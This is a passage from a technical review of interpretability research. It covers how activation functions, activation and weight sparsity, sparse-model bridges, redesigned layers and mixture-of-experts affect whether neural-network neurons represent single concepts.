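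In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were only 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The team suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. Some of the benefit in smaller models may have come from the LayerNorm, since a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

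The readable neurons included one for numbers that count people and three for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. SoLU made the most difference in early layers, where the team had understood almost nothing. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) also reports that training models with different activation functions raised their neurons' automated interpretability scores.

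But the LayerNorm may have restored the suppressed features. Apart from a learned rescaling, it gives every activation vector the same length. In the example, the vector for A alone has a length of 3.5 after the SoLU, and the vector for B alone has a length of 0.88. After the LayerNorm, both have a length of about 2.8. Feature B can then affect the rest of the network as much as A does, unless A is also present. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models contained both features like A and features like B. They rated neurons by their activations before the LayerNorm, where features like B are easy to miss.

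To check, one member of the team took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This is weak evidence, because he knew while sorting whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm. The recovery in performance supports the same conclusion, though a LayerNorm can also help by making a network easier to train, which was why the team had added it.

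In a note added later, the team was also more pessimistic about the ratings, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly. Many neurons in the toy network that computed absolute values had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so someone who looked only at their strongest activations would have thought them monosemantic. The 60% figure therefore counts neurons with a clear main meaning, some of which may also have other meanings.

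### Readable solutions in toy networks

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes small networks that have readable neurons without a loss of performance. Earlier results with SoLU had seemed to show that making neurons readable reduces performance.

They used 512 artificial features, each present with probability 1/64, so that a typical input contained about eight. A fixed random projection compressed these into 64 numbers. The network, with one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons followed by a linear layer, had to recover the strengths of all 512 features, and training minimised the squared error. Because the researchers knew the features, they could present each one alone and calculate how monosemantic every neuron was:

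rᵢ = (neuron i's strongest response to any feature) / (the sum of its responses to all features)

They generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if rᵢ was above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic neurons. So the training process determined whether the network reached a readable solution or an equally good unreadable one.

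The layer had twice as many neurons as features, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the mixing. The result is closer to the accidental mixing described earlier, because it depends on how training happens to go. However, the most mixed neurons here responded to most of the features, whereas accidental collisions typically put two features on the same neuron.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept interference from making them fire, as in the earlier toy models. The researchers used this to steer training towards the readable solutions:

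1. They started the biases near −1. The inputs to the neurons were typically only about 1/8 at first, so no neuron fired and the network could not yet learn.
2. They applied weight decay to the biases, which slowly shrank them towards zero until some neurons began to fire and learning started.
3. They turned the weight decay off for the second half of training, so that it would not affect the final solution.

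Every learning rate tested then produced a highly monosemantic network, with a loss about the same as before or slightly lower. An L1 penalty on the activations could achieve a similar result, but it needed tuning because too strong a penalty raised the loss and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic.

Even these networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons computed an almost linear function of the input that adjusted the confidence of the network's outputs. Searching them for features would have found nothing useful, although the other neurons were easy to interpret.

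The method also depended on sparse features. Neurons became more polysemantic as the average number of features present approached the 64 input dimensions, and almost none were monosemantic at about 128. In a harder task, which required absolute values, negative starting biases were enough only with a high learning rate or slow weight decay. The team also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

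Networks that started with negative biases had slightly lower losses than the others when the layer had more neurons than features, but did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that networks mix features because they have too few neurons. They tried to reduce the computation wide layers need by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation.

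### How mixing can lower the loss

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had expected that they could build a monosemantic language model, but that it would perform much worse than an ordinary one. By October 2023 they had decided that the approach had a more basic problem.

Brian Chen trained models in which only one neuron fires at a time, the extreme case of sparsity. This rules out superposition, because a feature can't be represented by a direction that combines several active neurons. But each neuron still responded to several features, and Chen then constructed a small example that shows why.

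Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together. Each is always followed by its own token. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and predicts the next token from that alone. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct token. The table also includes the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct token and 0 for the others).

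| Neuron fires on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | A, B, C or D | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | A | B, C or D | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B | C or D | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

When one of four features is present, a neuron that fires only on feature A identifies it when it fires but leaves three possibilities when it doesn't. A neuron that fires on both A and B always narrows the four possibilities to two, which gives a lower cross-entropy even though it never identifies a single feature. This advantage doesn't depend on superposition, because there is only one neuron.

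Mixing features in one neuron helps much more when there are more features. With 100 equally common features, a neuron that fires on one of them lowers the cross-entropy from 4.61 to 4.55, while one that fires on 50 lowers it to 3.91. An on/off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, and very few properties of text are that common.

Squared error favours neither kind of neuron. In this example it is 0.5 for both, and with any number of equally common features it stays the same however the neuron divides them. Jermyn and colleagues, who trained on squared error, likewise found mixed and unmixed solutions with equal losses. Sparse autoencoders also minimise squared error, so Bricken and colleagues did not expect their dictionaries' latents to have this problem. But language models train on cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture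 could make one fully monosemantic.

The calculation shows only that, in this example, cross-entropy favours mixing when there are too few neurons and one feature per neuron when there are enough. Mixing helps when one neuron has to deal with four features. With three neurons, of which at most one can be on, the layer has four possible states, one for each neuron and one in which all are off. The loss can reach zero only if each feature has its own state, so each neuron must respond to exactly one feature, and the fourth feature must leave them all off.

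In the remaining experiments, which used real text, neurons stayed mixed even though they fired alone. Bricken and colleagues describe these experiments only briefly and don't give scores for how mixed the neurons were.

### The Sparse Transformer

Three years later, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined strict sparsity with very wide layers. Korznikov had also led the work that compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones, which suffered from the lack of any known features to check against. The new model was meant to supply them. Its MLP layers compute

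MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where each row of V_in is a neuron's read vector and each column of V_out is its write vector. As in a TopK sparse autoencoder, only the K largest activations survive. The difference is that these are the network's own neurons, which it uses to predict text, so there is no reconstruction error to explain. And because all other activations are exactly zero, a feature can't get through the layer as many weak activations, as it may have done with SoLU.

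The researchers trained 35 small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each had five layers and a 256-dimensional stream. They combined seven widths, from 1 to 64 times the stream's dimension, with limits of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons per layer or no limit. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired. Most of their analysis uses a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, at most eight of which are active on any token. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead at the end of training, compared with 23% in a model twice as wide with the same limit.

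They tested 100 random neurons from this model and 100 from each of three dense models, which had no limit on active neurons. For the automated interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini used its description of a neuron to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. Half of the examples activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
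| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |

The dense model matched for width did only slightly better than the one matched for loss, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Extra width alone therefore explains little of the improvement.

The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises, verbs about planning, or the lesson at the end of a story. They included passages on which each neuron fires only weakly, whereas the SoLU team rated only passages that contained strong firings. The neuron for lessons remains consistent at a tenth of its peak, where it fires on words such as "that" after "learned". Another neuron is less clear. It fires most strongly on the colon or dash that introduces a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:", but at a tenth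 of its peak it fires on "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

#### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that could produce this prediction without the others. They used simpler measures than those defined earlier. Faithfulness was the probability of "eat" with every MLP neuron outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its normal probability. Completeness was the same ratio with only the circuit's neurons set to zero, so lower is better.

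A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Its early neurons respond to words in the prompt, to named characters and to hunger, and its later neurons make verbs, including "eat", more likely. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its usual activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

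They repeated the search for 15 other prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough for a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median was 12. Completeness was less consistent. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left 90% of the word's probability. Other neurons can evidently produce the same prediction, so those three don't fully explain it.

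These circuits are small partly because of the architecture. At most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons can fire on a token, so the circuit for a ten-word prompt is chosen from no more than a few hundred activations. The count also excludes the attention layers, which keep working normally. Still, the neurons in the circuit for "eat" have meanings that fit together, which a limit on their number does not guarantee.

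#### What sparsity costs

From the losses of the 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues derived a formula:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the layer's width as a multiple of the stream's dimension, and K is the number of active neurons. Allowing fewer active neurons raises the loss, and widening the layer lowers it. According to the formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

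That figure compares one sparse model with another, and the penalty is larger relative to a dense model. The chosen sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024 per layer, the usual width for a stream of this size. The extra neurons take computation even when they don't fire, because the layer has to calculate the inputs to all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest. The sparse model can skip nearly all the computation for writing to the stream, but its MLP layers still need about four times as many multiplications as the dense model's.

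In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues imagined a network that does computation only for the neurons that fire. Splitting a mixed neuron into several pure ones would then require no extra computation, and superposition would probably stop being useful. The Sparse Transformer avoids computation for inactive neurons only in the writing half of each layer. Korznikov and colleagues cite mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of a wide layer for each token, as evidence that very wide layers can be practical.

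It is unclear whether the formula holds for larger models or more varied text. The researchers note that their neurons mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, and that a model this small can't represent much abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

An earlier experiment with general web text had greater drawbacks. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied the TopK limit to the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons. In their largest model, only 64 of the stream's 2,048 numbers could be nonzero after each of the first 22 layers. The units responded more selectively to words, and raising the value of a single unit could make the model write about work or history.

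But perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy fell from 64% to 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 37% to 28% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25% on each. The limit therefore removed most of the model's advantage over guessing on these two tests, although Takahashi and colleagues say that it does not materially harm performance.

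A Sparse Transformer might lose less on the same text, because a limit on the residual stream probably does more damage than a limit on MLP neurons. Every layer communicates through the stream, which is also narrower than the MLP layers.

### One active neuron and eight

The Sparse Transformer's score is good evidence that most of its neurons have a clear main meaning, but a neuron can score well without being fully monosemantic. Suppose eight of the ten active examples in a neuron's test reflect its main meaning and the other two reflect an unrelated one. A description of only the main meaning would get those two wrong and could get the other 18 examples right, for a score of 0.9, which is higher than the model's average. The test also chooses active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires, so weak secondary meanings rarely appear in it. The result therefore does not refute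 Bricken and colleagues, who denied only that a language model could be *fully* monosemantic.

The number of active neurons also makes a large difference. A token usually has several features at once, such as being the word "the" and being part of a physics text. If only one neuron can fire, it has to represent the whole combination or ignore part of it. A layer would need 100,000 neurons to represent every combination of 1,000 words and 100 topics this way. If two can fire, 1,100 are enough, one for each word and one for each topic. Real text has many more kinds of features than these two, so a layer with one active neuron is always too narrow to give each combination its own neuron, and the cross-entropy calculation predicts mixing in that case. A layer with eight active neurons can represent up to eight features separately, so it can represent many more combinations with the same width.

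The simplicity of the stories probably helps too. A layer of 8,192 neurons may have room for most of the features useful for predicting TinyStories, but general text refers to far more people, places, subjects and languages. If so, the two results are compatible, and mixing should return when a layer has too few neurons for the features in its text, even if only eight can fire at once.

Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, so part of this is easy to test. The narrowest model with a limit of eight has only 256 neurons per layer. If its neurons scored nearly as well as the wide model's, sparsity would explain most of the wide model's score, and the cross-entropy argument would matter less in practice than Bricken and colleagues believed. If they scored much worse, the number of neurons that a model needs for general text would become the main obstacle.

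## Training networks in which few connections are kept

Activation sparsity limits how many neurons fire on a token, but each neuron can still read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit the connections instead. They trained transformers at OpenAI in which almost all the weights are zero. (Leo Gao also led the earlier work on the GPT-4 dictionary.)

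Spreading a feature out uses up many of a sparse network's few connections. Suppose ten neurons depend on whether the current token is inside a string. If the network stores this on one coordinate of the residual stream, it needs one connection to write it and ten to read it. If it spreads the feature over 50 coordinates, it needs 50 connections to write it and 500 to read it. A dense network has all these connections anyway, but a sparse one would have to give up 539 others. Spreading a concept over several neurons also takes more connections, since each neuron needs its own.

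Weight sparsity also gives the stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many. Individual coordinates of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels, can therefore have their own meanings.

In an informal note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that the main advantage of weight sparsity is the absence of interference weights, the connections that exist only because feature directions overlap. However, nothing directly stops two features from sharing a neuron, and sharing requires extra connections only if later units have to tell them apart.

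### Training and testing the models

The models have a design similar to GPT-2's, and most have eight layers and a stream with 2,048 channels. They learn to predict Python code that GPT-4 models wrote. Training enforces sparsity as follows:

1. At each step, the optimiser updates all the weights, including those that are zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the largest weights (ignoring sign) survive and the rest become zero. A zero weight can come back later if an update makes it large enough.
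3. The surviving fraction shrinks gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at most of the points where a layer reads, computes or writes. This limit is much looser than that of Korznikov and colleagues, who allowed only eight of 8,192 neurons to be active. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much led to larger circuits at the same loss.

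They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to follow a variable's name with ".add" if it holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token.

The circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search learns an on/off switch for every node, penalizes each node left on, and mean-ablates the rest.

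The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model sparser while keeping its size fixed gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss.

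Counting edges favours sparse models, however. If 20 nodes feed 20 others, a dense network has 400 edges between them, while a sparse one might have only a few dozen. In a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, using small models trained on English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a period, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So sparse models usually do have smaller circuits, but the factor of 16 probably overstates how much less there is to understand.

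### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. The head then copies an average of those tokens' "values", giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. The circuit works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer put two signals on the stream. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
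2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the current token.
3. The copied value makes the matching closing mark more likely.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Only some of its nodes have a single meaning across all the training code.

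Gao and colleagues also tested their claim that the head's query is constant. Across ordinary code, fixing the query at a constant value raised the loss about 18% as much as setting the query to zero, so the claim is a good approximation but not exact.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or, if the list is nested, "]]":

1. The token "[" writes to three channels of the stream.
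2. A head in layer 2 adds these signals together and averages the result over all the tokens so far, with nearly equal weights. The average serves as the model's measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses this measure as its query and responds only when it is high enough, which makes the model predict "]]".

Averaging is an unreliable way to count open brackets, because one among 10 tokens gives the same average as two among 20. A long nested list can therefore look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by adding unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment.

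These tests are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size is, because they used new kinds of input and the length test used the whole, unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count in a similar way, although different mechanisms could cause the same failure.

The description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons used in the computation it explains, and the researchers rescaled two of the remaining nodes by hand to compensate. They checked that the omitted attention layer mostly repeats the depth signal from layer 2. Replacing that layer's contribution to the depth channel with a rescaled copy of the signal raised the loss about a sixth as much as removing the contribution did.

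### Circuits that pruning can invent

A small circuit can reproduce a behaviour without showing how the full model produces it. Drori demonstrated this with prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". About 10 nodes were enough to choose between "he" and "she". Drori then pruned the same model for a nonsensical task, in which "is" should follow prompts with male names and "when" those with female names. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The nonsensical task took more nodes, but pruning still assembled a circuit for a behaviour that training had given the model no reason to learn.

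Pruned circuits can also behave differently from the full model on prompts unlike those used for pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the last word matches the gender of the first person named. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of prompts in which both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that got almost all the same-gender prompts wrong.

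LayerNorm may explain part of the problem. Removing most nodes makes the stream's activations smaller, and LayerNorm then amplifies what is left. A few nodes can therefore have a much larger effect than they do in the full model. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The replication also used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' mean ablation but may have made them less faithful. With mean ablation, even the choice between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. For comparison, Arora and colleagues could use about 100 MLP neurons to control subject–verb agreement in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant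 activations with their values on other inputs rather than their averages.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) compared an ordinary image classifier with versions pruned of 70% or 90% of their weights, limiting LayerNorm's amplification in the comparison. The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original model's circuits, respectively, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights everywhere. Their circuits had slightly more nodes than the original model's circuits, which contained 15% of all nodes on average.

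Removing weights from a finished network therefore doesn't necessarily simplify its computations. OpenAI's approach imposes much greater sparsity and does so during training, when the network can still reorganise itself, so this evidence doesn't test it directly.

### What remains mixed

On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues often found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models. When the task was to track a variable's type, they could explain only the main steps. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token "set()" when the code defines the variable. Later, another head uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the current position.

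They suggest that some polysemanticity may remain because a small amount of superposition among a few nodes is useful to the network. The models may also still be too narrow, since their layers have thousands of units and large dictionaries have millions.

Testing single weights gives a rough idea of how much remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python rules to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

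For a rule to pass, keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight everywhere. Keeping it only where the rule did not apply could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and work reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
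| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes single weights easier to explain, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule for when they matter. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the rules mostly use one to three neighbouring tokens and can't easily describe meaning or long-range structure. However, even a reliable rule doesn't explain what a weight does.

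A neuron's weights can also reveal detail that is not visible in its activations. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers, so it could be described simply as a digit detector. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method found a separate rule for each, some for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The neuron seems monosemantic when described broadly but divides into more specific parts when described in detail, much as dictionary latents split.

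### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that the fastest circuits in a graphics processor multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights efficiently. Training also takes extra compute because the optimiser still calculates updates for all the zero weights.

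The researchers expect better software and training methods to reduce the efficiency gap, but they don't think scattered weights can ever match dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge a year later. Longer training didn't solve the problem, because it lowered the models' loss but generally made their circuits larger.

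Sparse training can save compute when training text is limited and the model has to see it repeatedly. In that setting, sparse models can match the accuracy of dense ones with roughly 8 to 10 times less training computation, according to *When Data Is Scarce* (2026). But that result is for the level of sparsity that makes the best use of compute, which may not produce readable circuits.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways forward: more efficient training, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

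### Bridges to an existing network

Gao and colleagues tried the second option by training a sparse model together with bridges to an already trained dense model. The two models have the same number of layers, with a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's stream into the sparse model's, keeping only the largest values, and a decoder that converts it back.

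Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose latents are the channels of a working sparse model. The model's few weights connect one layer's latents to the next layer's, which an ordinary SAE doesn't provide. The method combines a dictionary for the existing network with a second network trained to be readable.

Besides the usual next-token loss, training uses three others:

- a reconstruction loss, which makes each encoder predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and each decoder do the reverse
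- a loss for runs that start in the dense model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse model
- a loss for runs that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense model

Both kinds of mixed run have to give the same predictions as the dense model alone. This requirement is stricter than reconstruction, because the layers on the other side of a bridge have to be able to use the information that crosses it. But each run crosses only once. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP sublayers, which allow 256 combinations of dense and sparse, and training covers only a few of them.

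The researchers tested bridges between four-layer models on two tasks. In the sparse model, they found a channel that indicates whether a string began with a single or double quotation mark. For a double-quoted string, they set this channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted one, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a closing single quotation mark.

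In the other test, they changed a channel that helps predict whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction also moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

These results show that directions found through the bridges affect the dense model as expected. They don't show that the dense model computes its answer with the sparse model's circuit, and the researchers chose both channels by hand. Matching a large model on all kinds of text would also take a great deal of compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

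### Adding sparsity after training

Another way to use an existing model is to rewrite its weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. This creates units between A and B that each read from and write to a limited number of coordinates. They choose A and B so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of the model's activations.

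They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small in this way. After they retrained the nonzero values, the model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch. The converted model's circuits were about as small as the other model's on two tasks and worked better on two others.

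However, the comparison used about 68% sparsity and no limit on activations, so it doesn't show that the method could replace training at 99.9% sparsity. The model's original neurons also remain in place between the rewritten matrices, presumably as polysemantic as before. Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that all the new units are monosemantic.

Sparsity can also simplify attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate for each pair of tokens in each attention head of existing models. They then trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections with a target loss of 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44% with a target of 2.29, compared with 2.25 originally.

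On a task that required copying a letter from earlier in the text, 9 attention heads accounted for at least 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than the original's.

This method doesn't separate the features in MLP neurons, but it can make dictionaries easier to use. Draye and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five attention heads carried 80% of the influence from latents for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

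## Changing layer design, adding experts and splitting neurons

Limiting the number of active neurons or connections makes a network easier to interpret, but raises its loss or the computation it needs. If neurons mix features for reasons other than limited capacity, other changes might help without imposing these limits. Researchers have tried layers that train better, layers divided into separate sub-networks, and methods that split polysemantic neurons in a trained network.

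### InceptionV1 with better layers

The last layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 network, was long a standard example of unreadable neurons. When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied it, they found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer. He later retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with what he calls ordinary improvements, architectural changes developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version are easily interpretable.

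One well-known improvement of this kind is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so each layer has to pass on everything that later layers need, including information it doesn't use itself. Some neurons could plausibly serve a second function as a result. The 99% figure is for modern designs such as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that has residual connections and differs from InceptionV1 in many other ways. Comparing old and new designs therefore can't show which change made the neurons readable. That would require adding the changes one at a time.

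The tools for interpreting neurons also changed. Cammarata's team judged neurons partly with the improved feature visualization it used on the cat-and-car unit. According to 高, this visualization also made many more of the original InceptionV1's neurons interpretable. The "almost none" result therefore comes from older tools and the 99–100% result from newer ones, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the new layers. The new layers probably still made a difference, because Cammarata says the original architecture produces messy deep layers even when he retrains it now.

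"Easily interpretable" is also a matter of judgement. Cammarata writes that similar scores for language models depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing, and he treats them only as a rough guide. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Rating random directions in the same layer in the same way would be a useful control. The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes such a baseline, but for language models.

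An informal essay can still establish that a readable network of this size exists, especially since Cammarata has put the network online for others to browse. Its existence counts against the idea that the original's neurons were mixed because it had too few of them. The new version has no more room for features, and it learns from the same images, so it should have about as many useful features to fit in. The last layer of the original has 1,024 neurons for a task with about 1,000 classes, so it could have given nearly every class its own neuron. The way training went may have mattered more than the available room, as in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, where how mixed the neurons were depended on the learning rate.

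Smaller networks are a harder test, because they have too few neurons for each class to have its own. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Neurons in the larger versions covered narrower categories.

In an even harsher test, researchers cut one early layer of InceptionV1, called 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer had no residual connection, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were readable but broad. One responded to curves and loops, and replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to many kinds of circles.

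The shortage account may not predict anything else here. In the toy models, networks with too little room leave features out unless they are sparse, and curves are very common in photographs. Two curve detectors for neighbouring angles are also easy to merge, since knowing that a curve is present is nearly as useful as knowing its exact angle. A better test would use rare, unrelated features and measure how much accuracy the network loses with the smaller layer.

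Cammarata predicts that better layers will make neurons readable without changing the network's size, and that shrinking a network will make its neurons broader but not more arbitrary. He checked both predictions by inspecting neurons. But the image classifier ResNet50 has residual connections and still has units that respond to both burritos and dog bodies, so residual connections alone can't be enough to make neurons readable. A dictionary fitted to a finished network provides no prediction of how the neurons would change under a different design.

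Results from using dictionaries on InceptionV1 are also mixed. According to 高, Cammarata found that a dictionary's latents responded several times more broadly than the neurons did. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that dictionaries revealed additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the angles the neurons covered. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses dictionaries because polysemantic neurons had limited earlier work on circuits in the later layers. If redesigned layers are as readable as Cammarata says, researchers could trace such circuits directly, but only in the redesigned network.

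A network may be hard to understand as a whole even if its neurons are readable. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

### Sending tokens to different experts

Many large language models already divide their MLP layers into parts. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token:

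1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. A softmax turns the scores into fractions. The router picks the k experts with the largest fractions and rescales these so that they add up to 1.
3. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its fraction. The other experts do nothing.

Developers use mixture-of-experts layers mainly because they save computation, but the design might also separate features. The easiest features to combine in one neuron are those that never occur together, such as a French verb ending and a Python keyword. If the router sends French and Python to different experts, no neuron in those experts receives both. Neurons can still mix features that go to the same expert.

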